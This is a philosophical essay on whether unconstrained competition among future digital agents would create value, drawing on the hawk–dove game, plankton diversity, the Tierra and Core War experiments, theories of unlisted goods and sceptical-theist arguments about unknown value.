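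The most efficient place for the line between pleasure and pain depends on the agent's job. Suppose a feeling uses resources in proportion to its intensity. A prospector who finds nothing on nine days out of ten and ten units of ore on the tenth would use the least by feeling nothing on ordinary days and a pleasure of 10 on the lucky one. A guard who loses nothing on nine days and ten units on the tenth would use the least by feeling nothing on ordinary days and a pain of 10 on the bad one. The same rule gives the prospector a good life and the guard a bad one. If resource use instead rises with the square of the intensity, the most efficient line is at the average result, and pleasure and pain cancel for both of them.

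Freedom from bodily injury would remove the pain of wounds and disease, but also some limits on suffering, because an exhausted animal collapses and a badly wounded one dies. If fear made an edited worker more productive, the fear could last as long as the work did. We therefore can't infer from the animal models whether such agents would mostly enjoy or mostly suffer. The more general idea that selection favours economy in feeling applies better to them, and it suggests that each agent would have little net pleasure or pain unless strong feelings helped it do its work.

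### How different theories would count the result

Whether a competitive future is good or bad overall depends on the theory of welfare as well as on what the agents feel. The table compares hedonism, a desire theory in which the desires of unconscious agents count, and the view that pleasure is only relief from pain or need. It leaves out any kinds of feeling unknown to humans.

| The winning agents | Hedonism | Desire theory | Pleasure as relief |
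|---|---|---|---|
| Feel nothing | Zero | Good if they mostly get what they want | Zero |
| Are conscious but feel neither pleasure nor pain | Zero | Good if they mostly get what they want | Zero |
| Enjoy more than they suffer | Good | Probably good | Zero at best, and bad if any of them suffer |
| Suffer more than they enjoy | Bad | Probably bad, since most would want the pain to stop | Bad |

Asking the agents whether they wanted to go on living would not settle which row applied. Bostrom suggests letting workers choose to stop existing if their lives became worse than not existing. But agents that made this choice would leave no further copies. After many rounds, nearly all the survivors would be agents that never make it, either because their lives are good or because they have lost the wish to die.

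## Whether competition yields variety or one winning design

Competition might make all surviving agents alike in one respect, such as an unwillingness to stop existing, but leave them different in every other. It might also make them alike in every respect, so that copies of a single best design fill the galaxy. Carlsmith's locusts are an obvious candidate for such a design, since an agent that wants only to grow and consume has no reason to live differently at the next star.

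Hanson expects variety. Foresight Institute's *Iterate the Game* quotes his prediction that our distant descendants will redesign their minds and bodies and "explode Cambrian-style into a vast space of possible creatures". (The Cambrian explosion was a burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago.) He also expects most of these creatures to live near subsistence, so he doesn't think variety depends on wealth.

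Anyone who values variety, complexity or novelty for its own sake will prefer many different designs to one winning design, because a trillion copies of one agent contain hardly more of these qualities than a single copy does. A hedonist would consider a trillion identical happy agents as good as a trillion different ones who are equally happy.

Variety still matters to a hedonist because it reduces the risk that competition produces nothing of value. Suppose that one design in ten enjoys its life, and that enjoyment does not affect which designs win. If one design takes over, there is a 90 per cent chance that no agent enjoys its life. If a hundred unrelated designs share the galaxy equally, that chance falls to about one in 38,000, though the expected number of happy agents is the same.

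### What keeps rivals different

Millidge gives several reasons why no animal has replaced all the others. Each animal has limited energy, so putting more into armour leaves less for speed. Further improvements to any one ability usually bring smaller gains. Each new species also creates opportunities for others, such as those that eat it or live on it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) adds that one species can quickly split into many when it gains access to new opportunities, for example by evolving flight.

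A limited budget preserves variety only if different places or opponents call for different ways of dividing it. If there is only one job to do, one division between speed and armour is best, and agents that divide their budget differently lose.

A more general protection is *negative frequency-dependent selection*, in which a trait is an advantage only while it is rare. Millidge argues that when one species becomes very common, the others gain more from abilities that counter it, so its advantage shrinks. He compares this to people banding together against someone who is taking over.

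Variety disappears if strategies form a single ranking, in which each strategy beats all those below it. Rock-paper-scissors has no such ranking, so no move can drive out the other two. Fast copying makes a takeover quicker. An animal can't copy another species' anatomy, but a software agent might copy a rival's best module overnight. Copying helps only if the module is still useful once every agent has it, and a module that works because it is rare loses its advantage as it spreads.

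### Hawks and doves

The *hawk–dove game*, a standard model in biology, shows how rarity can protect a strategy. Two agents compete for a prize worth 2. Hawks fight until one is hurt, and the injured hawk loses 10. Doves retreat if the other agent attacks. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning 2 or losing 10, so each gets −4 on average. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk takes the prize and the dove gets 0. Two doves share the prize and get 1 each.

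If a fraction *p* of the population are hawks, a hawk expects −4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 − 6*p*, and a dove expects 1 − *p*. The two are equal when *p* is 20 per cent. If only 10 per cent are hawks, a hawk expects 1.4 and a dove 0.9, so hawks multiply. If 30 per cent are hawks, a hawk expects 0.2 and a dove 0.7, so hawks decline. The population returns to 20 per cent hawks from either side, and this fraction equals the prize divided by the loss from an injury.

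This variety does not benefit the agents, who get 0.8 each on average, compared with 1 in a population of doves. The mix lasts only because neither type can displace the other.

If an injury lowers a hawk's payoff by 1 instead of 10, two hawks that meet can expect 0.5 each, more than the 0 a dove gets against a hawk. Hawks then do better than doves whatever the mix, so they take over and the average payoff falls to 0.5. Agents that can restore themselves from backups may lose little from injury, which would put them closer to this case than most animals are.

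A cleverer strategy can also end the variety. Suppose an injury again takes 10 off an agent's score, and some agents fight if they reached the prize first and retreat if they did not. If each arrives first half the time, two such agents never fight, and each averages 1. A hawk among them averages −1 and a dove 0.5. When this rule appears in the mix with 20 per cent hawks, it spreads until every agent follows it, and the agents are then better off than they were in the mix.

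Even the stable mix does not require two kinds of agent, because identical agents that each attack at random one time in five would produce the same balance. The game therefore shows that competition can preserve different behaviours, but flexible agents with a single design could show all of them.

### Plankton

Millidge's main example of variety under harsh competition is ocean plankton. They are enormously diverse, even though they live on sunlight and a few nutrients in water that looks much the same for miles, and multiply until there is nothing more to live on. If such conditions reduced everything to one optimal design, a super-plankton would have replaced the others long ago.

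According to the *competitive exclusion principle*, species that live in the same way on the same limited resources cannot coexist forever, because the most efficient one will slowly displace the others. Hutchinson (1961), in *The Paradox of the Plankton*, made famous the puzzle of why so many plankton species coexist anyway. He suggested that the weather changes conditions before any species can displace the rest. Later research confirmed that such disturbances can let many species coexist, and showed that the open ocean is less uniform than it looks because large eddies divide it into different regions. Simha, Pardo-De la Hoz and Carley (2022) go further and propose a "coexistence principle", which treats communities of many species as the rule in nature.

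If variety depends on storms and eddies, it might not survive among engineered agents that can control their surroundings. If it depends on the advantage of being rare, it is more likely to last, because the competitors themselves create that advantage.

The plankton are a good counterexample to the claim that relentless competition always produces a single design. They are much weaker evidence about what the winners would care about, because competitors can use different methods to pursue the same final aim. Each plankton species has its own way of surviving and reproducing, but none does anything else, and Millidge grants that plankton presumably have no values. A galaxy could similarly contain ten thousand kinds of locust, some fast, some armoured and some that rob the rest, that all want only growth.

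Some agents might choose not to compete. Foresight Institute expects that there will always be pockets of surplus where agents choose comfort over growth. Even if these pockets were a small minority of the universe, they could be far larger than our world. But the efficient majority would have to leave them alone. Foresight Institute hopes that a system of voluntary cooperation would achieve this, but such a system would itself limit competition.

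### Minds that merge

Later in his talk, Millidge speculates that competition among AI systems could reduce the number of separate agents. Distrust like that of the pharaoh for his general has limited the size of empires. Minds that can send copies of themselves would coordinate much more easily, so they might grow or merge into very large ones. He compares this to the origin of multicellular life, when cells that had lived separately formed bodies. The process might continue until only one mind was left. Millidge thinks such a state would be permanent, so the chance that the world had reached it would grow over time.

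A merged mind could still be varied inside. Millidge expects its parts to specialise much more than separate minds can. A liver cell can specialise in a way that a free-living bacterium, which has to do everything for itself, cannot. Someone who values complexity might be content with one enormous mind made of very different parts, but someone who values independent ways of life would still see a loss, since the parts would all serve the same whole.

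The speed of light also limits how far a mind can spread. Light takes about 17 minutes to cross a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit, so a mind that size would need many minutes for any thought involving all its parts. A mind that sent a message to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, would wait more than eight years for a reply. It would have to send successors that could act alone, and over time they might come to want something else. Millidge suggests that how fast values diverge in this way determines how large a region can share one set of values.

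He also describes "mind cancer", in which some parts of a merged mind begin to reproduce at the expense of the rest. Minds might merge to reproduce and then separate again, as slime mould cells do. Easy coordination could therefore produce a single mind in each star system but many across the galaxy.

### Parasites in Tierra

Researchers have watched variety arise and disappear among evolving computer programs. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, an artificial world in which programs copied themselves within a shared memory of 60,000 instructions. Ray started each run with one 80-instruction program that could only copy itself. Its descendants competed for memory and processing time. Copying was slightly unreliable, so some offspring differed from their parents. When the memory was about 80 per cent full, the system began deleting programs, mostly old ones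 and those that made errors. Ray gave the programs no goal and no scores.

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions the system executed. In one case, a single mutation made a program miscalculate its own length, so it copied only its first 45 instructions into its offspring. The offspring lacked the copying routine but could run a neighbour's. In runs that favoured short programs, these parasites multiplied faster than their hosts until hosts became scarce. Most parasites then died because they could not find a copying routine nearby, and the hosts recovered.

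Some hosts evolved resistance, and some parasites evolved ways around it. Other programs, which Ray called hyper-parasites, captured the processor of any parasite that ran their code and used it to copy themselves. After the hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct, programs evolved that could reproduce only next to similar neighbours. Cheats then evolved that sat between two neighbours and took control when one passed it to the other.

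Ray tested how parasites affect variety by turning off mutation and putting 20 sizes of host program together. After 30 million instructions, only the eight smallest sizes survived. When he repeated the experiment and added one type of parasite, 16 sizes survived, including the parasite. This was a single comparison, but it fits the idea that enemies preserve variety, presumably because parasites do best against whichever hosts are common.

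In a run of 2.56 billion instructions, programs of 1,180 different sizes appeared, and 367 of these sizes reached a population of at least five. Ray reports tens of thousands of different self-copying programs descended from a single ancestor. In several long runs where neither large nor small programs had a built-in advantage, programs 80 to 89 instructions long dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Programs about 400 to 800 instructions long then replaced them within another one or two million executed instructions. These runs followed the same broad course, although Ray did not measure how similar the programs themselves became. Two communities eventually died out, probably because their programs had grown too long to copy accurately.

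Programs in Tierra could read and run one another's code, but the operating system prevented them from overwriting it. Ray included this protection because unprotected programs in earlier systems tended to destroy one another. Tierra is evidence that competition can produce great variety when something protects each competitor from direct destruction. Under unconstrained competition, agents would have to provide that protection themselves.

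### What other digital organisms evolved

Lehman and Clune's collection contains 32 anecdotes about surprising results in digital evolution, which the organisers chose from 90 submissions. Because they selected the stories for being surprising, the collection is evidence of what can happen but not how often. In the collection, a creative result is one that is original and effective, whether or not it is good.

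In Avida, a system where programs can gain rewards by performing logical operations, about half of the populations independently evolved the most complex operation, checking whether two numbers are equal. In two cases, the path to the solution included a mutation that halved the program's fitness. Each of the successful populations performed the operation differently, using between 17 and 43 instructions.

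Another experiment bears more directly on whether helping others can survive competition when it puts the helper at a disadvantage. Researchers using a system called Aevol let digital organisms evolve to release a substance that helped their neighbours, then increased how much producing it reduced an organism's own reproduction. Most populations soon stopped producing it, but some continued, even when the researchers repeated this stage many times from the same starting population. In these organisms, the genes for the substance happened to overlap with genes essential for metabolism, so most mutations that stopped production also damaged metabolism. Agents that can redesign themselves might separate the two functions and stop helping others.

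Selection can also eliminate mutation, the source of new variety. When researchers let digital organisms evolve their own mutation rate, the rate eventually fell to zero. Most mutations are harmful, so organisms that avoided them did better in the short run, but the population could no longer adapt. Lehman and colleagues note that this does not happen when selection depends less on immediate fitness. A competitive world might therefore stop changing even if no perfect design existed.

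### Whether separate contests end the same way

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, measured convergence directly. They used Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors try to crash each other in a shared memory. Warriors can overwrite each other's code, unlike the programs in Tierra. The language model GPT-4.1 mini wrote new warriors and altered existing ones. In each round, the researchers evolved a warrior to beat the champions of earlier rounds. They ran this process from 96 different human-written starting warriors.

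The researchers measured what a champion could do by testing it against 317 human-written warriors and recording its score against each. They also compared the programs' source code, using another model to turn each program into a list of numbers. Over successive rounds, champions beat or tied more of the human warriors. Champions from different runs also came to have more similar patterns of scores, but their code did not become more similar. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the eyes of insects and mammals, which evolved separately to do similar work.

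The convergence was weak. It was visible only when the researchers combined many runs, and their fitted curve implies that complete convergence would take an exponentially large number of rounds. They also did not find an unbeatable warrior. One strong example defeated about 80 per cent of the human-written warriors and tied with another four per cent.

When each new warrior faced only the previous champion, the runs contained many rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Making each new warrior face up to ten previous champions reduced the number of cycles by 77 per cent. In nature, a species can lose its defences against an extinct rival because that rival does not return. Agents with good archives might keep their defences against past rivals, and competition among them could then come closer to a single ranking.

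The experiment gave the relationships that kept Tierra varied little opportunity to develop, because each run followed one line of champions and the old champions never adapted to the new ones. All the runs also used the same language model, whose tendencies may explain some of the convergence. Variety still helped in the search for each champion. The researchers kept the best warrior of each of many behavioural types, and the search produced weaker champions when they kept only the best warrior overall.

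The results from Tierra and Core War are compatible, because one world can contain hosts, parasites and cheats while separate worlds end up with much the same set of them. If competition across a galaxy worked like this, there might be many kinds of agent around each star, but much the same kinds from star to star.

### Novelty and value

Counting new designs gives a parasite the same weight as a composer. Ray's figures, for example, include programs that captured other programs' processors. In another of Lehman and Clune's stories, robots had to find food and avoid poison, and could signal with blue lights. When some robots learned to treat a blue light as a sign of food, competitors evolved to light up beside the poison. The trick was original and effective, so it met the collection's definition of creativity.

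Digital evolution has also produced things that people admire. A university art show accepted an evolved work and gave it an award, when 35.5 per cent of submissions were accepted and 21.3 per cent received awards. However, the system that produced the work used a neural network to score how interesting each new picture was. Evolved dance music did well in clubs, but the programmers had rewarded tunes for resembling hits, and a musician had chosen the best results. In both cases, the selection included a standard that people had chosen for the sake of art or music.

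Tierra had no such standard, which makes it a closer model of accidental value. Ray quotes the researcher Peter Cariani's warning that devices which evolve their own criteria of success would not be useful for human purposes, because their criteria might diverge from ours. But different criteria are not necessarily worse. To decide whether anything in Tierra was good, an observer would need to know which new things are worth having, and counting them would not show this.

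## Goods that appear on no human list

If philosophers studied everything that Tierra's programs ever did and found nothing on Frankena's list, they might still have missed a kind of good that no list includes. Whether that is possible depends on what makes a thing good, and philosophers give two main answers.

### Whether there could be such goods

Moral realists hold that some things are good whatever anyone thinks or wants, just as a number is prime whether or not anyone has tested it. Nobody has written down most of the primes, and on this view there is no reason to expect that people have listed every good. A realist can even accept goods that no human could learn to appreciate. But realists then have to explain how anyone finds out what is good. If human feelings evolved to keep humans alive, and goodness doesn't depend on those feelings, it would take some luck for the existing lists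 to be right, let alone for someone to recognise a good missing from them.

The rival answer ties value to what someone would endorse. *Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a version by the philosopher David Lewis, in which a thing is valuable for you exactly when you would want to desire it if you knew it perfectly and were thinking as clearly as you could. This explains why value should matter to anyone, because it is hard to see how a thing could be good for you if you would not care about it however well you knew it.

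Lewis's theory still allows for goods that are missing from every list. People may fail to want something because they have never encountered it, or because they lack the senses to perceive it. Bostrom uses this point to defend exploring *posthuman* lives, those with capacities far beyond the ones present humans have. He argues that what makes such lives good could already be among our values, even though nobody has clearly understood it yet.

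Perfect acquaintance may be hard to make sense of, though. If you could appreciate some good only after gaining three new senses and a mind a thousand times as large, the person who enjoyed it might no longer be you. Bostrom compares this to Christian souls losing many bodily attributes before they enter heaven, where a sceptic may doubt that the same person arrives. He thinks people survive additions to their capacities more easily than subtractions, as long as most of their important memories, activities and feelings remain. Agents that have redesigned themselves many times under competition would probably keep few of these, so what they endorse is poor evidence of what humans would endorse.

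Alien goods could still matter to humans indirectly. A father who can't bear his daughter's music may be glad that she enjoys it, and reflection need not change either attitude. Similarly, if humans would, on reflection, want other minds to have whatever those minds would want on reflection, then unfamiliar goods in a distant galaxy matter to humans. But this argument covers only things that some agent wants, so it assigns no value to intricate machinery that nobody cares about. It also implies that something good happens whenever a locust-like agent burns a star, provided the agent would endorse this on reflection. Anyone who rejects that implication has to decide which alien wishes count, and will probably use the human lists to do so.

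Reflection may also lead people to different answers. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares present moral agreement to the closeness of two people who have each walked ten metres from the same spot. If they walk for a hundred miles in slightly different directions, they will end up far apart. Forethought expects advanced AI to raise ethical considerations that humans might never have thought of, but people who start from different views could still diverge further without making any mistakes. On Lewis's theory, the same unfamiliar thing could then be a good for one human and not for another.

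### Why the lists may be incomplete

Everyone who has drawn up a list of goods had a human brain and lived little more than a century at most, which makes them a small and uniform sample of possible minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* describes a gardener whose hot peppers have never flowered in early spring. She can reasonably conclude that no hot pepper does if she has grown many varieties, but not if she has grown only habaneros. The goods that humans know may be a similarly narrow sample, in which case we can't infer from them what all goods are like.

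Bostrom argues that humans have access to only a tiny part of the possible ways to think, feel and relate to one another. Chimpanzees can't understand human ambitions or the subtleties of human relationships, and he sees no reason why biology would limit other animals but not us. Humans might lack the brainpower for posthuman thoughts, as they do for picturing a 200-dimensional sphere or for reading and perfectly remembering every book in the Library of Congress. He doesn't claim that such thoughts would be logically impossible for humans.

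Humans enjoy music and jokes because they happen to have two of the special faculties Bostrom mentions, an ear for music and a sense of humour. An intelligent species with neither would leave music and jokes off its list of goods and not notice that anything was missing. Some animals have sonar or a magnetic sense, but Bostrom doubts that humans and animals between them have every possible faculty. A faculty that none of them has might make possible something as good as music.

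However, this argument supports unlisted bads as well as unlisted goods. Bostrom says it is not far-fetched that some of these other ways of being are extremely valuable. Others could be extremely unpleasant, and beings able to enjoy an unknown kind of music might also be able to suffer from an unknown kind of noise. Bostrom also has in mind careful explorers who go one step at a time, whereas competition would take agents wherever growth was fastest.

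The philosopher Daniel Howard-Snyder argued that some goods probably lie outside human understanding, partly because people have made discoveries about value before and partly because moral considerations are complex. Almeida and Oppy call these the Progress and Complexity arguments in *Sceptical Theism and Evidential Arguments from Evil*. If people failed to appreciate wild nature for most of history, they may well be failing to appreciate some other good now.

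The first of these arguments works only if past changes of mind were discoveries. Forethought points out that people who grew up with modern values will naturally think history has moved in the right direction. If the industrial revolution had happened in China, modern values might be less individualistic, and people might be just as sure that they had made progress. A list of goods may therefore grow because people have learned something or because their tastes have changed.

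Many supposed discoveries also concern evils. People who turned against slavery, for example, mainly recognised that it was wrong. Forethought suggests that people may now be overlooking another evil, the slaughter of some 200 million chickens a day. If the past is any guide, future additions to the lists will include evils too.

### Candidates and their defenders

A few thinkers have proposed goods that most lists omit and that competition might produce. These goods are each on at least one person's list, since someone has defended them, but they give some idea of what an unlisted good could be like.

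One candidate is complexity, or more exactly *organic unity*, Moore's 1903 term for a whole whose value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. In his example, an unseen beautiful object and bare consciousness each have little value, but consciousness of a beautiful object has a great deal. Moore did not think that complexity was good as such. But if he was right, nobody can work out the value of a new kind of whole by checking its parts against a list. Robert Nozick went further in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) and proposed that a thing's intrinsic value is, roughly, its degree of organic unity. On his view, a thing is more valuable the more diverse its parts are and the more tightly they form a whole.

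Competition would probably produce much organic unity, which is Nozick's measure of value, because a merged mind or an interstellar probe has to make very different parts work together. But competition can also reward simplicity, as when Tierra's parasites spread because they were shorter than their hosts. The main objection to Nozick's measure is that an efficient secret police also tightly unites many different parts. A defender could reply that the secret police destroys the unity of its victims' lives, which lowers the total. The value of a competitive world would then depend largely on what happened to the losers. Some people hope that beauty is simply functional elegance, as in a gazelle, but Carlsmith doubts this, since he finds missiles not very beautiful and factories only "okay".

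The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston III argued in the 1980s that ecosystems have value beyond that of the creatures in them, because they keep generating new kinds of life. This view comes close to treating competition itself as good, since competition does much of the generating in nature. Rolston was writing about living nature, so someone would have to argue that competing software counts too. If it does, unconstrained competition would produce this good for as long as it kept producing new forms. An obvious objection is that the process also destroys nearly everything it creates. Someone could admire the results and still think it wrong to produce them this way.

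Others propose the growth of intelligence or power as a good. The British philosopher Nick Land has argued that an intelligence that uses itself to improve itself will out-compete one that pursues any other goal, and he welcomes this. Effective accelerationism, a movement that began online in 2022, has a similar outlook. Its founders claimed that physics favours civilisations that capture ever more energy, and urged people to help this happen. Competition would produce this good almost by definition, since intelligence and energy help agents win. But something can be bound to win without being good, as a plague may be. People attracted to a galaxy of growing minds may also be thinking of the knowledge those minds would have, and knowledge is already on Frankena's list.

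The most hopeful candidate comes from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist. He thought that evolution was leading to an "Omega Point", where increasingly complex and conscious minds would unite with one another and with God. Carlsmith likens this to Land's view, "except it's good", because love and consciousness grow along with power. If Teilhard was right, competition would eventually lead to the greatest good. But his confidence that evolution would reach this point doesn't seem to rest on independent evidence. By Carlsmith's account, Teilhard ruled out extinction by an asteroid because he thought God clearly wanted humanity to reach the Omega Point.

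### Unknown goods and unknown bads

There is at least some argument for each of these candidates, but none for a good that nobody has ever named. Anyone who takes the possibility of such a good seriously also has to take seriously the possibility of bads that nobody has named.

Suppose an observer finds an unfamiliar feature in the invented star system from the first section, whose thousand colonies had a total value of 20 units. The observer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the feature adds 50 units, a 10 per cent chance that it subtracts 50, and an 80 per cent chance that it makes no difference. The feature's expected value is 0.1 × 50 − 0.1 × 50, or zero. Someone who considered only the possible good would wrongly add five units to the system's total.

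The star's expected total is therefore still 20. The true total is 20, 70 or −30, so the star has a 90 per cent chance of being good on balance. If the guards' pain were four times as bad, the total from known goods and bads would be −10, and the star would have a 90 per cent chance of being bad on balance. In both cases the observer's best guess depends entirely on the known goods and bads.

The known goods and bads matter less when there is more unknown value. With a hundred independent features of this kind, the expected total would still be 20 units, but together the features would typically add or subtract more than 200, so the chance that the star was good on balance would fall to about 54 per cent. An observer who suspects that human lists leave out nearly everything important should therefore be almost completely unsure whether the star is good, rather than hopeful that it is.

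### Goods beyond our ken

Philosophers of religion have studied inferences about unknown goods most closely, because of a dispute about suffering. William Rowe discussed a fawn that burns to death in a forest fire. He argued that since nobody can think of a greater good that would justify God in permitting this, there probably isn't one, and so there is probably no God. *Sceptical theists* reply that God's reasons may involve goods beyond human understanding. Someone who concludes that a competitive world contains nothing of value because they can see nothing of value in it makes the same kind of inference, and faces a similar reply.

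Stephen Wykstra argued in 1984 that failing to see something is a good reason to think it absent only if you would probably have seen it had it been there. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a doctor drops a needle, looks at it and says it is free of bacteria. This is unreasonable, because a contaminated needle would look the same. Similarly, a human who watched data pass between alien minds might see the same thing whether or not the exchange had value.

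Failing to find an unlisted good is strong evidence against its existence only if the search would probably have found it. Suppose an observer starts with a 50 per cent credence that a galaxy contains an unlisted good, and would notice such a good one time in ten. After finding nothing, the observer should lower this credence only to about 47 per cent. An observer who would notice the good nine times in ten should lower the same credence to about 9 per cent.

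A failed search is thus at least weak evidence, although Wykstra at first denied that suffering was any evidence against God. Almeida and Oppy imagine discovering a billion other inhabited planets in our galaxy, where trillions of intelligent beings live in unrelieved misery. They find it absurd to deny that this would count even slightly against a perfect God. According to an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism*, Wykstra later called his original claim "reckless".

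Michael Bergmann's scepticism is more general. He holds that we have no good reason to think that the goods we know of are representative of all possible goods, and he says the same about evils and about the connections between the two. He does not claim that they are unrepresentative. His view is a problem for the star calculation as well as for Rowe, because anyone who gives good and bad a 10 per cent chance each already has an opinion about the unknown. If Bergmann's scepticism rules out such opinions, we cannot say that the expected value of the unfamiliar feature is zero, or give it any other value.

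Almeida and Oppy reply that this would undermine ordinary moral reasoning. Suppose you could easily stop the murder of a child. You see a strong reason to intervene and no reason not to, so you conclude that you should. But here too you are inferring that there is no reason against intervening because you haven't found one. If you couldn't say that unknown goods were unlikely to justify standing by, you wouldn't have sufficient reason to act. Similarly, a government that could prevent an economy based on torture would have to hesitate in case the torture produced something wonderful that no human could recognise.

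Some sceptical theists answer that people have to live with this kind of doubt anyway, because nobody knows all the consequences of an action. Others answer that God has commanded people to prevent evil, so they needn't work out what is best overall. Someone who hopes competition will produce goods that humans don't recognise has no such command.

Tooley tries to justify our ordinary confidence with a symmetry principle. He argues that, before we know any particulars, an unknown property is as likely to count against an act as for it, and likely to have the same weight either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Evil* illustrates this with an act that seems very wrong, allowing someone to kill a child. Suppose there are two unknown properties of equal weight, one that would make the act better and one that would make it worse. If the act has both or neither, it is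 as wrong as it seemed, and if it has only the bad one, it is worse. It could be permissible only if it has the good one alone, so at least three of the four possibilities leave it wrong.

Tooley also calculates that if *n* such events all seem wrong to permit, the chance that none of them really is wrong to permit must be less than 1/(*n* + 1). To see why in a simplified case, suppose the unknown properties either justify permitting an event or don't. With nine events, they could justify any number from zero to nine. If these ten possibilities are equally likely, the chance that they justify all nine is one in ten.

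Richard Otte objected that this treats the possible justifications for different events as independent, when a single unknown good might justify all of them. If Rolston is right that the creative process is valuable, its value might compensate for countless losses from competition taken together, and counting those losses one by one would be misleading.

### What could break the symmetry

Collin (2018), in *What the argument from evil should, but cannot, be*, objects that Tooley treats unknown properties as randomly distributed. If God exists, God permits only events that are permissible overall, so any event that seems wrong to permit has a hidden justification. Assuming a random distribution therefore already assumes that God does not exist.

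Collin compares this to a doctor who diagnoses a rare disease from blue spots on the tongue. Everyone with the disease has the spots, but so do five per cent of healthy people. If one person in 100,000 has the disease, only about one in 5,000 people with spots has it. If a new therapy has wiped out the disease, nobody with spots has it, even if the spots were once a good sign of it.

Collin's objection doesn't apply to unconstrained competition. He accepts that Tooley's symmetry may well hold if nothing selects events for their goodness, and in unconstrained competition nobody does. Competition selects whatever spreads, so it would favour unlisted goods only if they spread more easily than unlisted bads. An observer who knows nothing about either can't say which spread more easily. Teilhard's view is an exception, because it implies that the whole process favours goodness.

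An agent with a new sense would presumably seek whatever was delightful about it and avoid whatever was horrible, even if no human ever understood either. This seems to me the most promising reason to expect more unlisted goods than bads, though such value would not be wholly accidental, since the agents would be pursuing what they enjoyed. They would need some freedom to act on their preferences, because under heavy competition they might have to use the new sense wherever it was most productive, however unpleasant that was.

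Competition can also change what agents seek until their choices no longer show what is good for them. Forethought warns that people could design digital minds that never complain and that genuinely enjoy kinds of servitude that might still be bad. A competitive market might favour such minds.

An argument for a particular candidate can also break the symmetry. Someone who found Nozick persuasive might think there was a 10 per cent chance that organic unity was worth 50 units and only a 1 per cent chance that it was equally bad. Its expected value would then be 4.5 units. But that figure depends on the argument for organic unity, so it is no reason for optimism about goods that nobody has argued for.

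It would also help to be able to study unfamiliar features and remove the bad ones. The feature in the star system would then have a 10 per cent chance of adding 50 units and no chance of subtracting any, so its expected value would rise from zero to five, less whatever the study required. The careful exploration that Bostrom recommends could make this possible. In unconstrained competition, an agent that stopped to study the feature might fall behind, and even if it learned that the feature was terrible, it could not make its rivals remove the feature.

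## What natural evolution's record can show

Evolution on Earth is the only very long competition whose results people can examine. Organisms have competed for light, food and mates for more than three billion years, and until people began to breed plants and animals, nobody steered the process toward good outcomes. It still produced minds that love, play and make music. People who hope that competition would produce value by accident can cite this as an example.

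### The case for trusting evolution

The strongest version of the argument starts from the early Earth, where nothing could enjoy or understand anything. Friendship, knowledge and the appreciation of beauty came later, through organisms that out-reproduced others. The change also seems to have a direction. Bostrom, who rejects the argument, describes a trend from unconscious life to language and reason. Cultural and technological change, which resembles evolution in some respects, then gave billions of people longer and richer lives. If blind mutation and slow breeding achieved this much, faster competition among cleverer agents might achieve far more. Bostrom calls this confidence the *Panglossian view*, after Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who thinks everything is for the best.

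Millidge argues more narrowly that harsh competition made creatures like us, so if a model predicts that harsh competition destroys everything of value, "somewhere the model is wrong". This one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that competition always destroys value, but it does not show what usually happens.

A bolder version of the argument appears in the comments on *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), a debate about the dangers of advanced AI. The commenter timtyler predicted that superintelligent machines would probably be "super-moral", because evolution leads to technical, scientific and moral progress. Another commenter, whom timtyler addresses as Carl, agreed that such machines would be better than humans at building reputations and institutions, but argued that the effect of these skills depends on the goals of whoever has them. Loyalty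 and cooperation within Genghis Khan's army helped it kill millions of people. The Khan reportedly planned to turn settled land into grassland until someone persuaded him that living subjects could pay tribute, so self-interest limited the killing it had also made possible.

timtyler replied that evolution had produced the value that exists now and "will produce the value in the future". He added that humans are part of this process and not an alternative to it. In his view, Genghis Khan was a detail in a longer history in which cooperation eventually beats conflict. A commenter on Muehlhauser and Goertzel's *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* argued along the same lines that evolution tends to produce large cooperative systems and seldom produces arbitrary goals.

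Even if evolution produced everything valuable on Earth, it also produced every creature that has ever suffered there. Expecting competition to create value because evolution did would also mean expecting a future full of suffering. To support optimism, the record has to show that evolution favours good things over bad ones, not just that it produced both.

timtyler also objected to judging future minds by imagining one picked at random. Most possible buildings are heaps of rubble, he said, yet the world is full of skyscrapers. He is right that a forecast should look at the process that makes the minds. But skyscrapers exist because architects aim at them, so they are a poor guide to what happens when nobody aims at anything good.

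### Luck, and who is left to look

Bostrom has two criticisms of the Panglossian view. Past progress may have been luck, and even if it was not, it need not continue.

Luck is hard to rule out because of an *observation selection effect*, which occurs when evidence can reach only observers in certain situations. Suppose that life begins on a million planets. On an optimistic hypothesis, 90 per cent of them produce intelligent observers. On a pessimistic one, life dies out too early on 99.9 per cent of them, the figure Bostrom uses, and only about 1,000 ever have observers. On both hypotheses, all observers who study their past find a long ascent from simple cells to themselves, because the planets where life died out too early have no observers. Finding such an ascent on Earth therefore does not favour either hypothesis.

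This reasoning assumes that there are many living planets. If there were only ten, the chance that observers existed anywhere would be about one per cent under the pessimistic hypothesis, so our existence would be strong evidence against it. Some philosophers hold that one should favour hypotheses in proportion to how many observers they predict. By that rule, our existence favours the optimistic hypothesis by 900 to one even with a million planets. The rule is controversial, partly because it would let someone conclude that the universe is crowded without any astronomical evidence.

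The selection effect covers only what observers need to exist and wonder about their origins. They need intelligence and memory, and perhaps some cooperation, but less obviously music. If a species could become intelligent without music, then humans having it is some evidence, though from only one species, about what tends to accompany intelligence.

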